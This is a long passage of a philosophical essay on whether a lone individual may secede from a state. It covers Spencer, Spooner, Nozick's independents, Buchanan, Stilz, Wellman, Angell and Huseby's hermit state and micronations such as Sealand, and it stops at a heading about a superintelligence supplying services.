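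Spencer lets a lone seceder keep all her property and stop paying taxes, but she loses every claim to the state's services and accepts the risk that others will mistreat her. Spooner lets her keep her house and money, and he expects her to defend them herself or buy protection on terms she likes. She gives up her vote along with the benefits of membership. Mises would let only the majority in her district decide whether her land leaves the state, and they could take it into a new one even if she objected. Under Tideman's principle she would presumably keep the land only up to an equal share of its value, so a rancher who seceded with a valley would owe the rest of humanity something for it.

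None of this lets her travel beyond her own land. Spencer doesn't mention roads. Spooner argues that people who refuse to support a town's school or hospital should expect no share in it, and the same presumably goes for its streets. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) saw how serious this could become if all land and roads were private. A rich enemy could buy everything around a person's plot and trap her there, though she had done nothing wrong. Nozick refused to blame her for failing to buy a right of way in advance, or to make a theory of rights depend on whether a helicopter could lift her out. He dealt with the problem by limiting what people may do with property when they transfer or exchange it.

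A state surrounding a seceded house could trap the owner without malice. If it treated her as a foreigner, she might need a visa to go to the shops, much as Garry Davis needed one at Dulles Airport. Rothbard proposed that enclaves should have rights of access by contract. But the state would have to agree to the contract, and it could charge whatever it liked.

In *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, John Tomasi expects that few people would use a right of individual secession because they would lose so much by leaving. He still defends the right against Buchanan's worry that countries would break up yard by yard. Tomasi argues that if a citizen could leave with her land but chooses to stay, she becomes responsible for taking part in her state's affairs. Sharp's objection to treating residence as consent applies here too if seceding would leave her confined to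 her own land.

### Nozick's lone holdout

Spencer thought his outlaw could harm nobody as long as she remained passive. But a person without a state's protection will sometimes have to protect herself. Suppose her neighbour, who still belongs to the state, steals her horse, and she goes to his house to take it back and punish him. May the state stop her?

Nozick considers this problem in a world that starts without a state, where people buy protection from private agencies. He wants to show, against anarchists such as Rothbard, that something like a state could arise there without violating anyone's rights. In an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, the philosopher Eric Mack explains why one agency, or a federation of them, would come to dominate each area. People want their quarrels to end peacefully and cheaply, which is easier if both sides use the same agency, so the largest one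 keeps attracting more clients.

A few people, "perhaps even only one", live among these clients but have not joined the agency and enforce their own rights. Nozick calls them independents. On Locke's view, which Nozick cites, nobody may force a person into civil society, so the agency can't simply enrol them.

The agency might try to keep independents away from its clients. Its clients could bar from their land anyone who hadn't promised not to retaliate, which would leave the agency's territory full of holes. But an independent with the right weapons could still attack clients from her own land. Alternatively, the agency could let her punish whomever she liked and then punish her for any mistakes, but by then she might have killed an innocent client.

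So Nozick asks whether the agency may stop her in advance. He grants that she has as much right as anyone to punish people who wrong her. But she knows that punishing a man violates his rights unless he is guilty, so she may not punish him until she has established his guilt from the best position she could feasibly be in. If she decides by reading tea leaves, she acts wrongly even when the man did steal the horse.

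Everyone may resist a method of judging guilt unless he has good evidence that it is reliable and fair. The agency's clients can ask it to exercise this right for them. It can then publish a list of methods it accepts and punish anyone who uses an unreliable method on a client, even a guilty one. It has no right to punish people merely because they didn't get its approval first. If individuals had such a right, a criminal could refuse to approve any method and then punish whoever punished him.

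Up to this point the independent has every right that the agency has, including the right to resist unreliable methods, even the agency's. But only the agency is strong enough to act on its own judgement by punishing anyone who resists the procedures it trusts. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly because it comes from the agency's strength rather than from any special right to rule.

The agency must compensate her for stopping her, because she can no longer credibly threaten clients who might wrong her, and she might never have punished an innocent person. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid a merely risky activity for their own security must make up for the disadvantage this causes. In his example, people forbid an epileptic to drive. He might never have had an accident, and he now needs taxis, so the people who are safer without him on the road should help pay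 for them. They would owe nothing to a man they stopped from playing Russian roulette on them, because he could still live a normal life.

Nozick holds that a right to forbid something can be conditional on paying compensation. This is his reply to the objection that the agency either has a right to stop her and owes her nothing, or has no such right and should leave her alone. Mack gives the example of a dead tree that has a 10% chance of falling on the house next door. That may be too little risk to make the tree's owner pay for its removal, but too much for the neighbour to have to live with, so the neighbour may insist on removal and pay for some or all of it. On Mack's reading, the agency must tolerate very small risks, may suppress very large ones without payment, and may suppress those in between if it pays compensation.

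The cheapest way to compensate an independent is usually to protect her. The agency need not give her a policy free of charge, because enforcing her own rights would have cost her something too. If *F* is the price of a basic policy, *m* the money she would have spent on enforcing her rights herself, and *s* what else she can spare without hardship, the agency owes her

*F* − *m* − *s*,

or nothing if the result is negative. Suppose that a policy costs $1,000 a year, that she would have spent $200 on enforcement and that she can comfortably spare another $300. The agency must contribute $500. A rich independent gets nothing, and a poor one may get nearly the whole price. She can also refuse to pay her part and go without.

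This protection covers her only against the agency's paying clients, since they are the only people the agency stops her from punishing. If she quarrels with another independent and both are satisfied with their own way of settling it, the agency has no right to interfere.

She therefore keeps much of what Spencer and Spooner wanted for her. Nobody can make her join, and she pays no tax because, as Mack emphasises, Nozick's minimal state is funded by selling its services. But she can no longer judge her own disputes with the agency's clients. She also hasn't founded a state, since Nozick doesn't count a person who controls all the force on her quarter acre as a state. She has left most of the agency's jurisdiction but is still bound by its rules about punishing clients.

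The hardest case for Nozick is an independent who is as careful as the agency. Mack discusses this case for rival agencies, but it could also arise with a lone person. On Mack's reading of Nozick, the agency may demand evidence about her methods, inspect them regularly and enforce its own verdict on them, as long as it compensates her. She has an equal right to inspect the agency but no means of using it. Mack compares this to two people who notice the same abandoned $20 bill; the slower one has no complaint if the quicker one picks it up. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because the slower person never had the money, whereas the careful independent loses the use of a right she was exercising properly. Nozick does hold that if the agency delays her while it investigates and her method turns out to have been reliable, it owes her full compensation.

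A superintelligence would be an extreme case of an agency whose judgement prevails because nobody can resist it. It might have less reason to forbid self-enforcement in advance. Nozick's agency acts early because checking afterwards may be too late to save an innocent client, but a superintelligence that could stop any attack as it happened would seldom have that problem.

A lone individual who seceded might still acquire dangerous weapons. Nozick considers whether a dominant agency could forbid people from joining a competitor because the competitor might grow too strong. He points out that if self-defence justified this, each person could equally forbid everyone else from forming an agency in the first place.

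## Arguments that only a group can secede

Most philosophers who defend a right to secede would not give it to the lone householder whom Spencer and Spooner defended. Some think the right could not in principle belong to one person. Others appeal to the law of statehood, or to the value of governing together. These arguments might show that she must stay under her state's authority, or only that whatever she sets up on her land is not a state.

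### Buchanan's argument and the marriage analogy

Buchanan argues that secession is a group right because of what it is a right to do. Even if each Quebecer has a right to take part in deciding whether Quebec should secede, nobody can explain that decision without mentioning Quebecers as a group, because it is about whether the group should become independent. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* quotes him as concluding that the right to secede is not an individual right, if an individual right is one that a person can exercise independently.

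Tomasi replies that people often use individual rights to do things together, and that a list of those rights need not fully describe what they do. His example is marriage. Nobody can explain marriage without mentioning a couple, but couples don't need a group right to marry, because each person's right to choose a spouse is enough. In the same way, every member of a seceding group could claim an individual right to secede that they have all decided to use together.

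This answers Buchanan's argument. A right can be about a group without belonging to the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives the extreme case of one individual who holds a right that a whole people be self-determining. An invader would then violate her right, not the people's. The entry calls this logically possible but adds that hardly anyone today would accept the political morality needed to take such a claim seriously.

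Marriage is an awkward model for individual secession because nobody can marry alone. A person who finds no willing partner has a right to marry but can't use it. If secession is like that, a lone householder may secede with others but has to wait until she finds some. Tomasi therefore needs the further premise that one person can do everything secession involves by herself. She can put up a fence and stop paying taxes, but the analogy doesn't help settle whether she can found a state. It also gives no reason to think that anyone has a right to secede. That right needs a separate basis, such as the individualists' demand for actual consent.

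Marriage also binds only the two people who agreed to it, whereas secessionist movements nearly always want the whole province, including the homes of people who voted against leaving. If a province's secession were just many individual secessions on the same day, those homes would remain in the old state and the new one would be full of holes. Each person's right to withdraw herself and her own land can't add up to a right to take the whole province, since nobody has such a right over her neighbour's land. Buchanan's group right may therefore be needed after all to justify taking unwilling people along, but this is no objection to a person who wants to withdraw only herself.

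### Every yard a country

Buchanan describes a slide into secession by large groups, then by smaller ones, and finally by individuals, and jokes that it would end in "not Everyman's home his castle; rather, Everyman's yard his country". Tomasi suspects that Buchanan was really worried about this fragmentation.

Buchanan discusses the objection that allowing any secession, even by a province, would lead to the secession of single yards. He replies that this assumes an unlimited right to secede, whereas he thinks a group needs a sufficient justification, such as unjust annexation or the threat of extermination. Most provinces and homeowners lack such a justification.

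Tomasi puts no limit on the right and relies on the burdens of leaving to keep people from using it often. He doesn't want a patchwork of tiny countries, and he criticises libertarians who see that as the purpose of the right.

Buchanan's answer works even if leaving is easy, but it restricts the reasons for seceding, not the number of people who may secede. If a state has stolen one woman's farm, she has the sort of grievance he accepts, and letting her go would not lead to many more secessions, because few of her neighbours would have a similar grievance. Tomasi's answer is less convincing for a rich householder with her own well and solar panels, who might save more in tax than she lost in services. If enough people were in her position, their secessions could still produce the patchwork.

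### Peoples and populations in international law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives "everyone" the right to leave any country, but it gives the right of self-determination to "all peoples", and a single person is clearly not a people. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, notes that the UN Charter and the companion covenant on economic and social rights also speak of peoples, and that it is hard to say who counts as one.

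The International Court of Justice held in its 2010 Kosovo opinion that general international law contains no applicable prohibition of declarations of independence. A person who declares her house independent therefore presumably breaks no international rule. But her state also breaks none if it ignores the declaration and continues to tax her, so she has at most a permission to declare independence and no claim-right against the state.

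She would be much better protected if her house counted as a state. Lawyers usually start from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. *Micronations*, a legal survey of the hundred or so tiny countries that people have declared for themselves, finds no minimum population requirement and gives Vatican City's population as 800. It concludes that micronations are most likely to fail because they cannot keep the surrounding state out of their territory.

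One of the best-known micronations was the Hutt River Province, 75 square kilometres of land inside Western Australia with fewer than 20 permanent residents. In December 1977 its founder, Leonard Casley, declared war on Australia by telegram. He called the war off two days later and argued that the Geneva Conventions obliged Australia to respect a nation undefeated in war. Australia did not reply. Casley's dispute with the Australian tax office over about $3 million was still unresolved when he died in 2019. The survey finds that some states tolerate micronations and others respond with violence, but that all of them insist on enforcing their own laws in full.

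### The Duchy of Sealand

In 1978 a German court had to decide what makes a number of people the population of a state. The case concerned Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off the English coast that Roy Bates took over in 1967 and declared a principality. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, a German named Alexander Achenbach became a citizen of Sealand in 1975 and promptly tried to give up his German citizenship. Under German law a person could lose his nationality by voluntarily acquiring another. The authorities replied that Sealand was not a state and had no nationality to give him, so Achenbach sued.

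The Administrative Court of Cologne ruled against him on 3 May 1978. *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1978* (1980), a review of that year's German decisions on international law, summarises the court's reasoning. A state needs a territory, a people and an authority over that people. The platform was not territory, because it was man-made. The presence of a few individuals did not make a people unless they shared an essentially permanent life as a community with a common destiny.

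The court objected that Sealand's citizens had not taken its nationality in order to live with one another, and that they went on pursuing their individual interests elsewhere. It did not rest its decision on their number. It accepted that Sealand had 106 citizens and 30 to 40 permanent residents, although the real population was almost always four or fewer (Grimmelmann 2012, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*). The court found the government inadequate for a similar reason. It held that running casinos and places of entertainment was not enough, and that a state should also provide things like education and help people in need.

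A lone person could never pass this test, because she has nobody to share a common destiny with. Grimmelmann observes that Nozick's minimal state, whose members may want only to be left alone, would also fail it. The test would also be hard to apply evenly to existing states. Monaco is a state even though many of its residents moved there to pursue their individual interests.

Walter Leisner, a law professor who wrote an expert opinion in Sealand's favour, argued that international law sets no minimum number of citizens for a state. Grimmelmann replies that one person could then be a population, and the requirement that a state have a population would mean almost nothing, because anyone who went to court claiming to be one would meet it. That person could also be the government. This is a good reason not to call her a state, but it doesn't show that a state may rule her.

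The ruling kept Achenbach German, though it ordered no one off the platform. Garry Davis and Thomas Jolley could renounce their American citizenship without acquiring another. Achenbach was relying on a new nationality to end his old one, so when the court denied that Sealand was a state, it also blocked his individual exit.

Land can be outside every state's jurisdiction without being a state itself. Neither Egypt nor Sudan claims Bir Tawil, a stretch of desert between them. But such land has little protection if a state wants it. In 1972 followers of Michael Oliver, a Nevada property dealer, declared the independence of the Republic of Minerva on two reefs south of Tonga, which they had raised above the sea with sand. Tonga claimed the reefs, its neighbours accepted the claim, and Oliver's group left later that year. The law of statehood therefore allows a person to live outside every state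 if she can find somewhere to do it, but it doesn't give her the protection that a state has against its neighbours. She would badly need that protection if her land were an enclave.

Much of this legal argument would no longer matter under a single world authority, because there would be no other states to have relations with or to recognise a new one. A person who wanted to keep her house outside a superintelligence's jurisdiction would need a claim-right against the superintelligence, whether or not anyone called the house a state.

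### Why self-government might require other people

A defender of individual secession may not be much troubled by the word "peoples" in a treaty, because laws can change. A stronger objection is that self-government is valuable because people share it. If that is true, the right would have nothing to protect in the case of a lone person.

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz give a nationalist version of the argument. They hold that the right to decide whether a territory should govern itself belongs to an "encompassing group", roughly one whose culture shapes much of its members' lives and matters to how they see themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Miller says that nations have a "strong claim" to independent statehood, which other considerations, such as the risk of war, could still defeat. However much one Catalan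 wants to live in a Catalan state, she can't create one by seceding alone with her own land, because the national life she values takes place among other people.

Some recent theories drop the requirement of a common culture. Margaret Moore thinks a population has a claim to govern itself if its members share a political identity, are willing and able to govern a distinct territory, have a history of cooperating with one another, and occupy their land justly. A single householder can't meet these conditions, even if she owns her land fairly and has a strong sense of political identity, because a history of cooperation requires more than one person.

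Stilz also defines a people by its political cooperation, and explains why that cooperation matters. If a colonial government protected everyone's basic rights, most of us would still think its subjects had a complaint. Stilz argues that this is because people want to make their institutions as well as benefit from them. Citizens who obey the law willingly, pay their taxes and vote are keeping up a joint project, and they can see the state as something they have created together. On this view, a people under a just and competent superintelligence could still object that its institutions were not theirs.

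She contrasts these citizens with Albert Einstein, who reportedly said his allegiance to a government was like his dealings with a life insurance company. He would lose nothing he valued if an equally just foreign power annexed his country. A lone seceder, unlike Einstein, cares very much who governs her, but she has no joint project that she could ask others to respect.

Stilz, citing Raz, also argues that the number of people who want to secede matters. Redrawing a boundary burdens other people, and one person's interest in living under institutions she can accept is too small to justify that burden. The combined interest of a large group often does justify it. This argument is plausible when one person wants to move a provincial border, but less clearly so when she wants a border around her own house, because the burden on others shrinks along with the number of people who benefit.

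### Stilz on minorities that remain alienated

Some groups never come to see the state as theirs, even if it treats them justly. Morales-Gálvez (2021), in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, interviews Stilz about what the state owes them. In her view a minority has a moral claim to govern itself if three conditions hold:

1. Over a significant period, its members have been unable to affirm their participation in the state.
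2. They have representative, territorially based practices of political cooperation that they can affirm more willingly.
3. They have the political capacity to build minimally just institutions on that basis.

The group need not share a language or a religion, and it can identify itself. Stilz has indigenous peoples in mind, among others. The first condition requires alienation to be persistent because it can fade. In Hawaii, for example, American planters overthrew the monarchy in 1893 and the United States annexed the islands five years later, but Hawaiians eventually voted overwhelmingly for statehood.

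Meeting these conditions usually entitles a group to autonomy inside the state. Stilz thinks a moral right to secede is most likely where the group has also suffered an injustice or lacked proper political representation. She also allows secession without injustice in near-ideal cases, where almost everyone in the territory wants to leave, there is no real prospect of war, and both resulting states would be viable. If only a bare majority wants independence and many others want to stay, she generally prefers federalism because it gives each side part of what it wants. A danger of civil war can override even a strong claim, but the group still has that claim, and the state may have to redraw its boundaries once the danger has eased.

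A lone dissenter can meet the first condition, since she may have long felt like a foreigner in her own country. But she can't meet the second, because one person has no representative practices. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* gives the same reason for rejecting the claims of anarchists and socialists who live scattered across a country. Even a million of them would have no claim, though a small indigenous community with its own land and council might. The lone person therefore lacks organisation in a particular place, which large numbers alone would not supply.

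On this view, if she and enough like-minded people moved to the same district and built institutions there, they could eventually gain a claim to secede that none of them has now.

*Justifying Self-Determination* reaches a similar result by defining alienation differently. It treats alienation as structural, something people suffer as members of groups whose political position damages their civic standing. A person who dislikes her government isn't alienated by that definition, however unhappy she is. If she belongs to a group that the state treats as second-class, she is alienated, but the proposed remedy is more self-government for the group.

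Stilz also rejects the lone dissenter's claim because she thinks everyone has a natural duty of justice to take part in some minimally just state. Without a state, people would disagree about who owned what and which contracts were binding, and would have no impartial way to enforce an answer. If someone refuses every feasible state, Stilz discounts that refusal because it conflicts with what they owe other people. She acknowledges that this duty is controversial, and Spencer and Spooner would have rejected it because nobody consents to a natural duty.

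Even if people have a duty to live under a just state, that duty doesn't rule out every individual secession. A farmer on the border may be willing to live under a just state but prefer the one across the river. She isn't refusing the duty, so Stilz has to fall back on the practical objection that a state can't define property, prevent violence or plan roads house by house. States can manage some patchwork if they cooperate. Much of the Belgian municipality of Baarle-Hertog consists of small parcels of land inside the Netherlands, and the border runs through some of the buildings. But two established states run that arrangement, and it would be far harder with thousands of households that each made their own law.

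The shared-good argument still allows a person with no claim to self-determination to emigrate, and it allows a state to excuse her from some of its rules. Stilz also gives each individual a right of occupancy, which lets her live in a place, use it and return to it, and forbids others to remove her. This right is weaker than full ownership and gives her no power to make law there, but it means that a state may not respond to peaceful dissent by telling the dissenter to leave the country. The natural duty is more restrictive than the rest of the argument, because it would require even an emigrant to accept some state's authority wherever she settled. However, a duty owed to other people is hard to apply to a hermit who has no dealings with them.

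## The capacity test and the one-person state

Christopher Wellman argues in *A Theory of Secession* (2005) that any group may secede, even from a state that has treated it well, if the new state and the remainder state can both perform the functions that justify having states. The group doesn't have to be a people or have a shared project. Wellman expected few small groups to pass this test, but two later writers argue that a hermit can pass it.

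### Why Wellman limits the right to leave

Wellman starts from a position close to Spooner's. People may choose whom to marry and where to worship, and they may leave a spouse or a church that has done them no wrong. If they had the same freedom in politics, each citizen could withdraw from her state at any time, to form a new association with others or live under no government. Letting her emigrate would not be enough, because a state may tell her to obey or leave only if it already has authority over the land. If it had that authority before anyone consented, she was never free of its rule.

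Like Spooner, Wellman denies that voting shows consent. He still rejects anarchism because he values states for keeping people safe, and he thinks they can do so only over unbroken territory. If a state could coerce only the people who had agreed to its rule, subjects and non-subjects would live side by side, and the state could not secure the peace for any of them. Since he thinks some states are legitimate, he concludes that freedom of association can't be unlimited in politics.

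Wellman still has to explain why a state may coerce people who never agreed to it. He answers with a story, which Christopher Morris retells in a review of *A Theory of Secession*. Antonio picks up a hitchhiker, Bathsheba, and agrees to take her to the next town but no farther. Gangs turn out to be destroying the town, so Antonio must drive her away from it, whatever they agreed, because she is in great danger and he can help without sacrificing much. Wellman thinks a state may likewise make people accept its rule because their neighbours would otherwise be in danger. Morris replies that this justifies only the coercion needed to prevent serious harm, not taxes for universities. He also doubts that making people safer can give a state general authority over everyone in its territory.

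Wellman expects that if people were free to leave, departures would build up gradually until the state couldn't function. To the objection that almost nobody would be foolish enough to leave, he answers that leaving need not be foolish, because one person's taxes make no noticeable difference to whether a state survives. If most people stay, someone who leaves can stop paying and still live beside a peaceful country, and if most people leave, she avoids paying into a state that was collapsing anyway. Each person therefore does better by leaving, whatever the others do, although they would all be better off if they all stayed.

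This argument gives no reason to keep people in when their departure would do no such damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wellman holds that a state's claim to a region depends on using it to perform a state's functions. If the region could govern itself and the rest of the country could function without it, that claim is weak, and the inhabitants' wish to leave can defeat it. Wellman doesn't expect countries to splinter as a result, since he thinks a group's ability to run a state falls as its population and resources shrink. He defends the right to secede without being enthusiastic about secession, as someone might defend no-fault divorce while thinking that too many couples separate.

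In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), Wellman and Andrew Altman made the test more definite. A group has political capacity if it can adequately protect its members' human rights and respect the rights of everyone else. They take the relevant human rights from Articles 3–20 and 25–26 of the Universal Declaration, leaving out Article 21 because they don't regard democracy as a human right. They also deny that their theory would lead to "hyper-balkanization", in which pockets of sovereign territory form inside a larger state. They say such small units would lack political capacity.

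### Why weakness in war does not count

Angell and Huseby (2023) point out in *Secession and Political Capacity* that Altman and Wellman never explain why small units must fail. Altman and Wellman can't use the obvious explanation, that a village can't defend itself against an army, because they hold that a people keeps its right to self-determination even when a conqueror has taken away its ability to govern itself. They also hold that a colonial power can't cancel a colony's right by withholding the resources the colony would need to show it could govern.

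Angell and Huseby draw from these cases the general rule that injustice by outsiders doesn't count against a claimant's capacity, whether the claimant is a nation or a village. They add that without this rule a state could veto any secession by threatening to make the remainder state fail the test, for instance by poisoning its own citizens' drinking water.

The rule makes capacity rather hypothetical, since a claimant can have it and still be unable to keep its people alive next to an aggressive neighbour. Angell and Huseby accept this because they are asking only whether a moral right to secede exists. Other considerations, such as peace, may outweigh that right, in which case nobody should act on it.

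### From a mountain valley to a hermit

After dealing with defence, Angell and Huseby identify health care and education as the human rights a small state would find hardest to protect, because these take the most money and organisation.

Angell and Huseby's first case is Aran, a Pyrenean community of about 10,000 people inside Catalonia. Aran has its own language and opposes Catalan independence. They ask whether Aran could leave Catalonia if Catalonia left Spain. Its schools and clinics would be worse than Catalonia's, but Altman and Wellman require them only to be good enough and don't say how good that is. Morris had made the same complaint about the earlier book. If Aran fell short alone, it could pool its services with other small communities, each specialising in some branch of medicine or teaching. Angell and Huseby would give Aran a right to secede on condition that it joined such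 an arrangement.

Whether Aran qualifies depends on where one sets the standard, so the paper adds a hypothetical case that would meet any standard. Jeff Bezos turns one of his American warehouses into a state called Amazonia and invites family and friends until it has 100 citizens. He flies them to the best hospitals in the world and flies in tutors for them. Amazonia has almost no land and hardly any people, but its citizens' rights to health care and education are safe. Monaco, a real state, covers less than two square kilometres, and nobody doubts that it can look after its inhabitants. A claimant's capacity depends on its resources, whatever its size or shape.

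A poor community could pass the capacity test with help from others. Angell and Huseby give the example of Baarle, the village of Belgian and Dutch enclaves described in the previous section. If the people in one enclave wanted their own state, and Belgium and the Netherlands were happy to keep teaching and treating them, they could cross the border for school or medical care. Their rights would be safe, so they could secede. Help from a rich individual or a company would also count, as long as the helper gave it willingly.

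The United States could presumably ruin Amazonia by closing the border around it and barring Bezos's jet from American airspace. Angell and Huseby reply that existing states depend on trade too, since none makes all its own medicines. If other countries were willing to sell to Amazonia, an American blockade would be wrongful interference, so under the rule about outsiders' injustice it would not count against Amazonia's capacity.

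In the last case, a woman of modest means wants to live alone in the woods, where she has enough food and water and bothers nobody. She needs neither money nor friendly neighbours. Her old state has already educated her. Competent adults may refuse medical treatment, so she may give up her right to health care. As long as others leave her alone, she can protect the human rights of her state's only member, herself. Angell and Huseby conclude that she has political capacity and may secede. They think her claim is harder to deny than Amazonia's, because it depends on fewer facts about the rest of the world.

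A state might try to prevent this by educating people only if they promised never to secede. Angell and Huseby answer that a state may not attach such conditions to a human right. If Spain offered free speech only to Catalans who gave up their claim to independence, the Catalans could refuse and wait for Spain to silence them. Spain would then be violating human rights, and by Altman and Wellman's own test it would lose its right to govern them.

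### What the hermit does to the theory

One of Altman and Wellman's central theses is that a legitimate state's right to self-determination does not reduce to the rights of its individual members. Angell and Huseby say this thesis is false, because if the hermit is a legitimate state, an individual can hold that right by herself.

The claim that a state's right belongs to its people collectively is not true of every possible state, but it might still be true of ordinary ones. A company's ownership of a building differs from its shareholders' separate property rights, even though a single person can also own a building. Similarly, Canada's right could belong to Canadians collectively even if a hermit with a one-person state held hers alone.

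Altman and Wellman might also try to exclude the hermit by appealing to their reason for recognising the right. Maguire (2022), in *A Nationalist Theory of Secession*, reconstructs that reason as respect. The members of a legitimate state achieve something together by running it, and outsiders who override them fail to respect that achievement. People who could run a state but have never had the chance deserve similar respect for their ability. A hermit has no collective achievement to respect. But Wellman illustrates the point about ability with a law against women driving, which insults each competent woman as an individual. If ignoring a woman's ability to drive disrespects her, ignoring her ability to run her own life seems to disrespect her too.

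The other consequence is a return to the consent theory that Wellman set out to avoid. Angell and Huseby argue that if an educated adult who gives up health care may leave even a flawless state whenever she likes, the state has authority over her only for as long as she agrees to it.

The theory still requires consent only from people who own land. Angell and Huseby assume that the hermit owns her hermitage and the food and water she lives on, and they set aside the general problem of how secessionists get a claim to particular boundaries. A tenant in a tower block may be as well educated as the hermit and as willing to do without doctors, but she has no land to take with her, so the state may go on ruling her whether she agrees or not. This is an odd result for a theory that began from the value of self-determination.

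Angell and Huseby mostly welcome the hermit's one-person state, though opponents of plebiscitary theories could treat it as a reason to reject those theories. If Catalonia were already independent, hardly anyone would think that Spain could rightly annex it against its people's will. Angell and Huseby think the reasons against annexing unwilling people are much the same as the reasons for letting them secede. They also hope that small groups and individuals would try out ways of living that others could learn from.

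### No more than an equal share

Angell and Huseby think that Altman and Wellman ask too little of people who leave. Under the original test, secessionists could take most of a country's wealth as long as the people left behind had just enough to run a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wellman answers that a rich region may leave but might have to keep supporting the poorer one, as a rich spouse does after a divorce. The encyclopedia objects that courts can enforce maintenance payments, but no comparable body could make a new state pay.

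Angell and Huseby's condition applies at the moment of exit. Those who leave must not end up with more resources per person than those who stay. If a state of *n* people has resources worth *R*, a group of *m* people may take at most

*mR*/*n*.

In a state of a million people with resources worth $100 billion, each person who left could take $100,000, and a group of 100 could take $10 million. Angell and Huseby accept that people who now have less than an equal share could gain by leaving.

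The result depends on what *R* includes. They speak of resources that the community holds in common, typically natural ones. On that reading, the condition limits how much land and oil Amazonia could take but leaves Bezos his private fortune, which lets Amazonia pass the capacity test. If private fortunes counted too, he could not take enough to keep the jet. The hermit would have no trouble under either reading unless her woods were unusually valuable.

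### Replies to Angell and Huseby

Few people seem to have answered the argument in print. Aalborg University's record of Angell and Huseby's paper shows one citation in Scopus, a large index of academic journals. Weltman's *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession* lists the paper among theories that let any willing group leave, but does not discuss the hermit.

Weltman proposes a rival test, under which a group may secede only if the world would be more just as a result. Plutocrats who wanted a new state to pay less tax would fail, and Amazonia might well fail too. So, presumably, would the hermit, because her leaving would not make the world more just, even if it would hardly make it worse. But Weltman admits that a right limited in this way is barely a right at all, since it disappears whenever leaving would not promote justice. Someone who thinks the hermit is entitled to decide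 for herself has little reason to accept the test.

*The Sovereign Individualist* (Bouwmans 2025), a master's thesis on people who declare themselves free of the state, comes closer to direct disagreement. Bouwmans argues that a state's internal functions concern relations among its members, so a single person neither passes nor fails this part of Wellman's test, and concludes that the theory can't settle whether that person may leave. Angell and Huseby's reading fits Altman and Wellman's wording better, because Altman and Wellman define capacity by human rights, which the hermit has even when she is alone.

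Altman and Wellman could reply that they require more than secure rights. They write that the crucial question is whether a population can establish "resilient institutions of governance", and the hermit has no institutions. But they also treat the list of human rights as a proxy for people's prospects of a decent life. If the hermit has those prospects without institutions, she seems to have already what the institutions were meant to provide. This argument is convincing as long as she is healthy, childless and far from anyone else.

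### Schooling, children and old age

The hermit passes the test only because a state taught her to read. Angell and Huseby concede this, and add that a world with no state able to educate anyone would be unjust by Altman and Wellman's standards. People would have a duty to rebuild capable states, and hermits could then leave them.

She might still owe something for her education. Sam lists repaying a country's investment in a person's skills among the obligations that leavers may have. Such a debt would set terms for her departure without cancelling her right to go. The state's claim would be weak for basic schooling, because Article 26 of the Universal Declaration makes it both free and compulsory. The claim would be stronger against someone who seceded just after the state had paid for her medical training.

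Children are a more serious difficulty. The hermit may give up health care for herself but not for her daughter. She would have to teach the girl adequately and get her to a doctor, so her claim would become as uncertain as Aran's. If she had a baby after seceding and couldn't provide these things, her state would presumably stop being legitimate. Angell and Huseby avoid this problem by considering only adults. They say a hermit state could last indefinitely if it kept admitting educated adults from elsewhere, but then other states would always have to bring up its citizens.

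The hermit's own waiver may not last. Only a competent adult can refuse treatment, and she might develop dementia. Refusing a treatment also differs from giving up access to it, because a patient who turns down an operation can usually change her mind the next day. A hermit with appendicitis may want to change hers too, but Angell and Huseby note only that hermits could often obtain some private care. If she couldn't afford it, the test would have let her secede based on a choice she no longer endorsed. A right to rejoin the old state would solve this, but the old state would then be insuring her without collecting premiums.

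### Neighbours and other hermits

Political capacity includes respecting outsiders' rights, which Angell and Huseby think is easy for someone who bothers nobody. They give her a right to refuse treatment only for diseases that others can't catch. Presumably her neighbours could insist on quarantine during an epidemic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that the test treats danger inconsistently. Wellman says there is no right to secede if the new state probably couldn't protect its members' basic rights. Altman and Wellman say that if the secession would probably start a war, the right exists but is outweighed. The entry calls this difference arbitrary, because the risk of a regional war is at least as serious. A hermit who grows vegetables poses too little risk to matter, but if she kept a laboratory full of pathogens, others would have good reason to interfere before she had wronged anyone.

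Angell and Huseby extend the hermit's right to any number of adults in the same position. This step is less secure than the original case. Suppose two hermits live on the same stream, and the one upstream builds a dam. Both want to act justly, but they disagree about who may use how much water. Angell and Huseby observe in a footnote that a one-person state has an easier task than a small group, because a group needs institutions to settle such disagreements. So if the two hermits form a single state, they need something like a court. If they form two states, they need a treaty or an arbitrator. The rule about outsiders' injustice doesn't help, since neither hermit is acting unjustly. Stilz concluded from disagreements like theirs that everyone has a duty to support some state.

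Large numbers of exits also bring back Wellman's worry about gaps in a state's territory. Police can drive round one hermitage that has left, but a hundred thousand such exits might make it impossible to run a water system or pursue a burglar. Some defenders of secession rule out enclaves. Maguire reports that Harry Beran, whose consent theory appeared earlier, includes a ban on enclaves among his possible conditions for secession, along with a ban on taking land that the remainder state needs for its defence. The ban on enclaves would exclude most households but not a farm on the coast or the border.

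Altman and Wellman's test sets a different limit by requiring that the remainder state still be able to function. Suppose a state of a million people needs 600,000 of them, no matter which, to function. The first 400,000 hermits may leave, but the next may not, even though she differs from them only in having applied later. A lottery or a waiting list would still make her right depend on what other people chose to do.

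David Gauthier, another defender of secession, accepts something like this. He describes a "weak right" that people must exercise in coordination, so that as many as possible get the association they want. Maguire objects that a person who may leave a club only in coordination with others isn't free to leave it. Such a limit on leaving makes Angell and Huseby's conclusion about consent less sweeping. Those who left early would live under government by consent, but the state could keep ruling those who were too late without their consent. How soon it could start refusing exits would depend on how much it needed its people.

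### If a superintelligence supplied the services

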